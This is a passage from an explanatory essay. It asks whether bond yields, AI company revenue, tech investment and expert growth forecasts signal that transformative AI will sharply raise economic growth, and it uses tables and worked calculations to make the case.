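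Inequality could even reverse the effect. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The gains from AI go mainly to shareholders. Everyone else fears for their wages and saves more, which pushes down the return on government bonds. Caleb Maresca, the economist who built this model, had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that earlier model, people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labour, so households need a high return before they will give up any of their savings, and one-year rates reach 10 to 16 percent before the AI exists.

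Bond prices around the release of new AI models could help decide between these theories. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the basic rule, they should have risen if investors had taken each good model as a sign of faster growth. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

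In the basic model, lower yields mean investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether AI news may shift expected wealth towards shareholders, as in Maresca's later model. Another explanation is that faster growth would make US government debt safer. That explanation looks weaker because the price of insurance against a US default barely moved.

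The pattern is also fragile. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, replicated it for closed models, but found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across both kinds, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. So there is some evidence that AI news affects the bond market, but little that investors treat it as news of explosive growth.

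### The argument from revenue

Revenue is a more direct measure of what AI can do for employers, because it depends on customers finding the models useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if models could replace knowledge workers, they would already earn far more than they do. Knowledge workers are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year, and an employer would pay part of a salary for a machine that did the same job. Patel doesn't accept slow adoption as an explanation, because he thinks a truly humanlike AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy.

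OpenAI reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. Their combined total of about $34 billion was less than 0.06 percent of the roughly $60 trillion that people worldwide earn from work each year. Tenfold revenue growth would raise that share to about 0.6 percent.

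People who expect a transformation reply that growth matters more than the level. OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in a year, and Halperin says in the Mercatus interview that Anthropic's had grown about tenfold. The table shows when combined revenue would reach $6 trillion, a tenth of the world's income from work, if it kept growing from its early 2026 level at various rates:

| Growth of revenue each year | Years to reach $6 trillion | Approximate date |
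|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.2 | spring 2028 |
| Threefold | 4.7 | late 2030 |
| Double | 7.5 | mid-2033 |
| 50 percent | 12.8 | late 2038 |

Growth this fast rarely lasts. A company can grow tenfold by winning customers from its rivals, but an industry can't. The world's stock of AI computing power has roughly tripled each year since 2022, so industry revenue could grow much faster than that only if revenue per unit of computing power rose. One year of tenfold growth is therefore weak evidence that revenue will grow tenfold a year for three years. Threefold annual growth for another five years would also be remarkable, though computing power has recently grown at that pace.

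Revenue also understates how much work AI does, because competition holds prices near the cost of running the models. For example, GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software cost $120,000. If the work would otherwise have taken five people 18 months at $200,000 a year each, GitHub paid 8% of the $1.5 million it would have spent on them. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so whatever they gain from it doesn't appear in OpenAI's sales. But revenue can also overstate AI's usefulness, since some customers are only experimenting and others are start-ups spending their investors' money.

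Low prices explain only part of the gap. If every dollar of AI revenue replaced as much labour as GitHub's did, $34 billion would correspond to about $425 billion of work, or 0.7 percent of world income from work. Patel is therefore right that the models of early 2026 were not doing most knowledge work. They may still have had the ability, because firms had barely begun to reorganise around them. Company spending on AI is consistent with both Patel's view that slow adoption is a sign of missing ability and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption would be slow even if models were very able.

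### What investment shows

Investors are spending much more on AI than customers are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested a combined $448.2 billion in 2025. That is about 1.5 percent of US GDP, although some of it paid for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

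Such spending shows that the companies expect AI to be very profitable, but not necessarily that they expect it to transform the economy. Suppose all of the money bought AI equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10 percent. The equipment would have to bring in about $118 billion a year after running costs. If the companies invested the same amount every year, five years' worth of equipment would be in use at once and would have to bring in about $590 billion a year. That is roughly 1 percent of the world's income from work, and an AI industry could earn that much in an economy growing at its usual rate.

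Andrews and Farboodi describe a study in which Wachter and Wachter combine technology companies' investment with industry forecasts in an economic model. The study concludes that the investment and forecasts imply high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty. Bond investors do not seem to expect such growth. The companies and bond investors may disagree about growth, or each company may be investing this much because it fears losing its existing business to a rival. Investment driven by that fear would be weak evidence of how fast the whole economy will grow.

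### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers. The forecasters might disagree about how AI will progress, or about how much the same progress would affect growth. A survey by Karger and colleagues, run by the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, separates the two. It asked people to forecast US economic growth overall, and then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

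In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios don't cover how widely firms would use AI.

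Here are the median forecasts for annual GDP growth:

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.)

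The late-2040s figures are more informative, because the earlier period ends before AI would reach the abilities described for 2030. The median economist would expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year nearly two decades after machines had surpassed people at most tasks. The US economy grew by about 4.1 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, although its population was also growing faster then. The AI experts would expect 5.3 percent, which is still far from explosive growth.

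The economists mainly cited slow adoption and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Their answers are also consistent with the weak-link models, since AI that surpasses people at most tasks could still be unable to do some essential ones.

For these economists, progress in AI ability is only weak evidence of faster growth. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. On average, they gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Weighting the forecasts by these probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. If the advances of 2026 persuaded them to raise the probability of rapid progress to 60 percent, with 30 percent for moderate and 10 percent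 for slow, their growth forecast would rise only to about 3.0 percent.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16.1 percent of the total, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was about AI and not about economics.

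Those numbers probably overstate the contrast. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it counts some disagreement about how capable AI will become as disagreement about its effects. The result also depends on who answered. A higher probability of rapid progress would change a person's growth forecast much more if they expected such progress to add 20 percentage points to growth rather than one. Among people like Korinek and Davidson, disagreement about how soon AI will automate nearly everything could matter much more.

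The sample was also small. The institute invited 4,866 experts, but the final group included only 69 economists, two of them from its list of especially well-known ones. Individual forecasts varied widely. Under rapid progress, the median economist put a 10 percent chance on growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s, and some AI experts forecast growth well over 10 percent. An earlier poll of European economists seemed more optimistic, with 64 percent choosing the answer that AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6 percent over the next decade. Many added that they expected a smaller increase, so the answer options probably influenced the result.

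Chow and his co-authors concluded from low interest rates that investors either think transformative AI is far off or are wrong about it. The survey suggests a third possibility, that investors expect extremely capable AI soon but, like the economists surveyed, think it will add only about a percentage point to growth. If investors were certain of that forecast, real rates would rise by one point under the Ramsey rule with γ at 1. At the 14 percent probability that the economists gave to rapid progress, the rise would be about 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from the effects of inflation and government borrowing.
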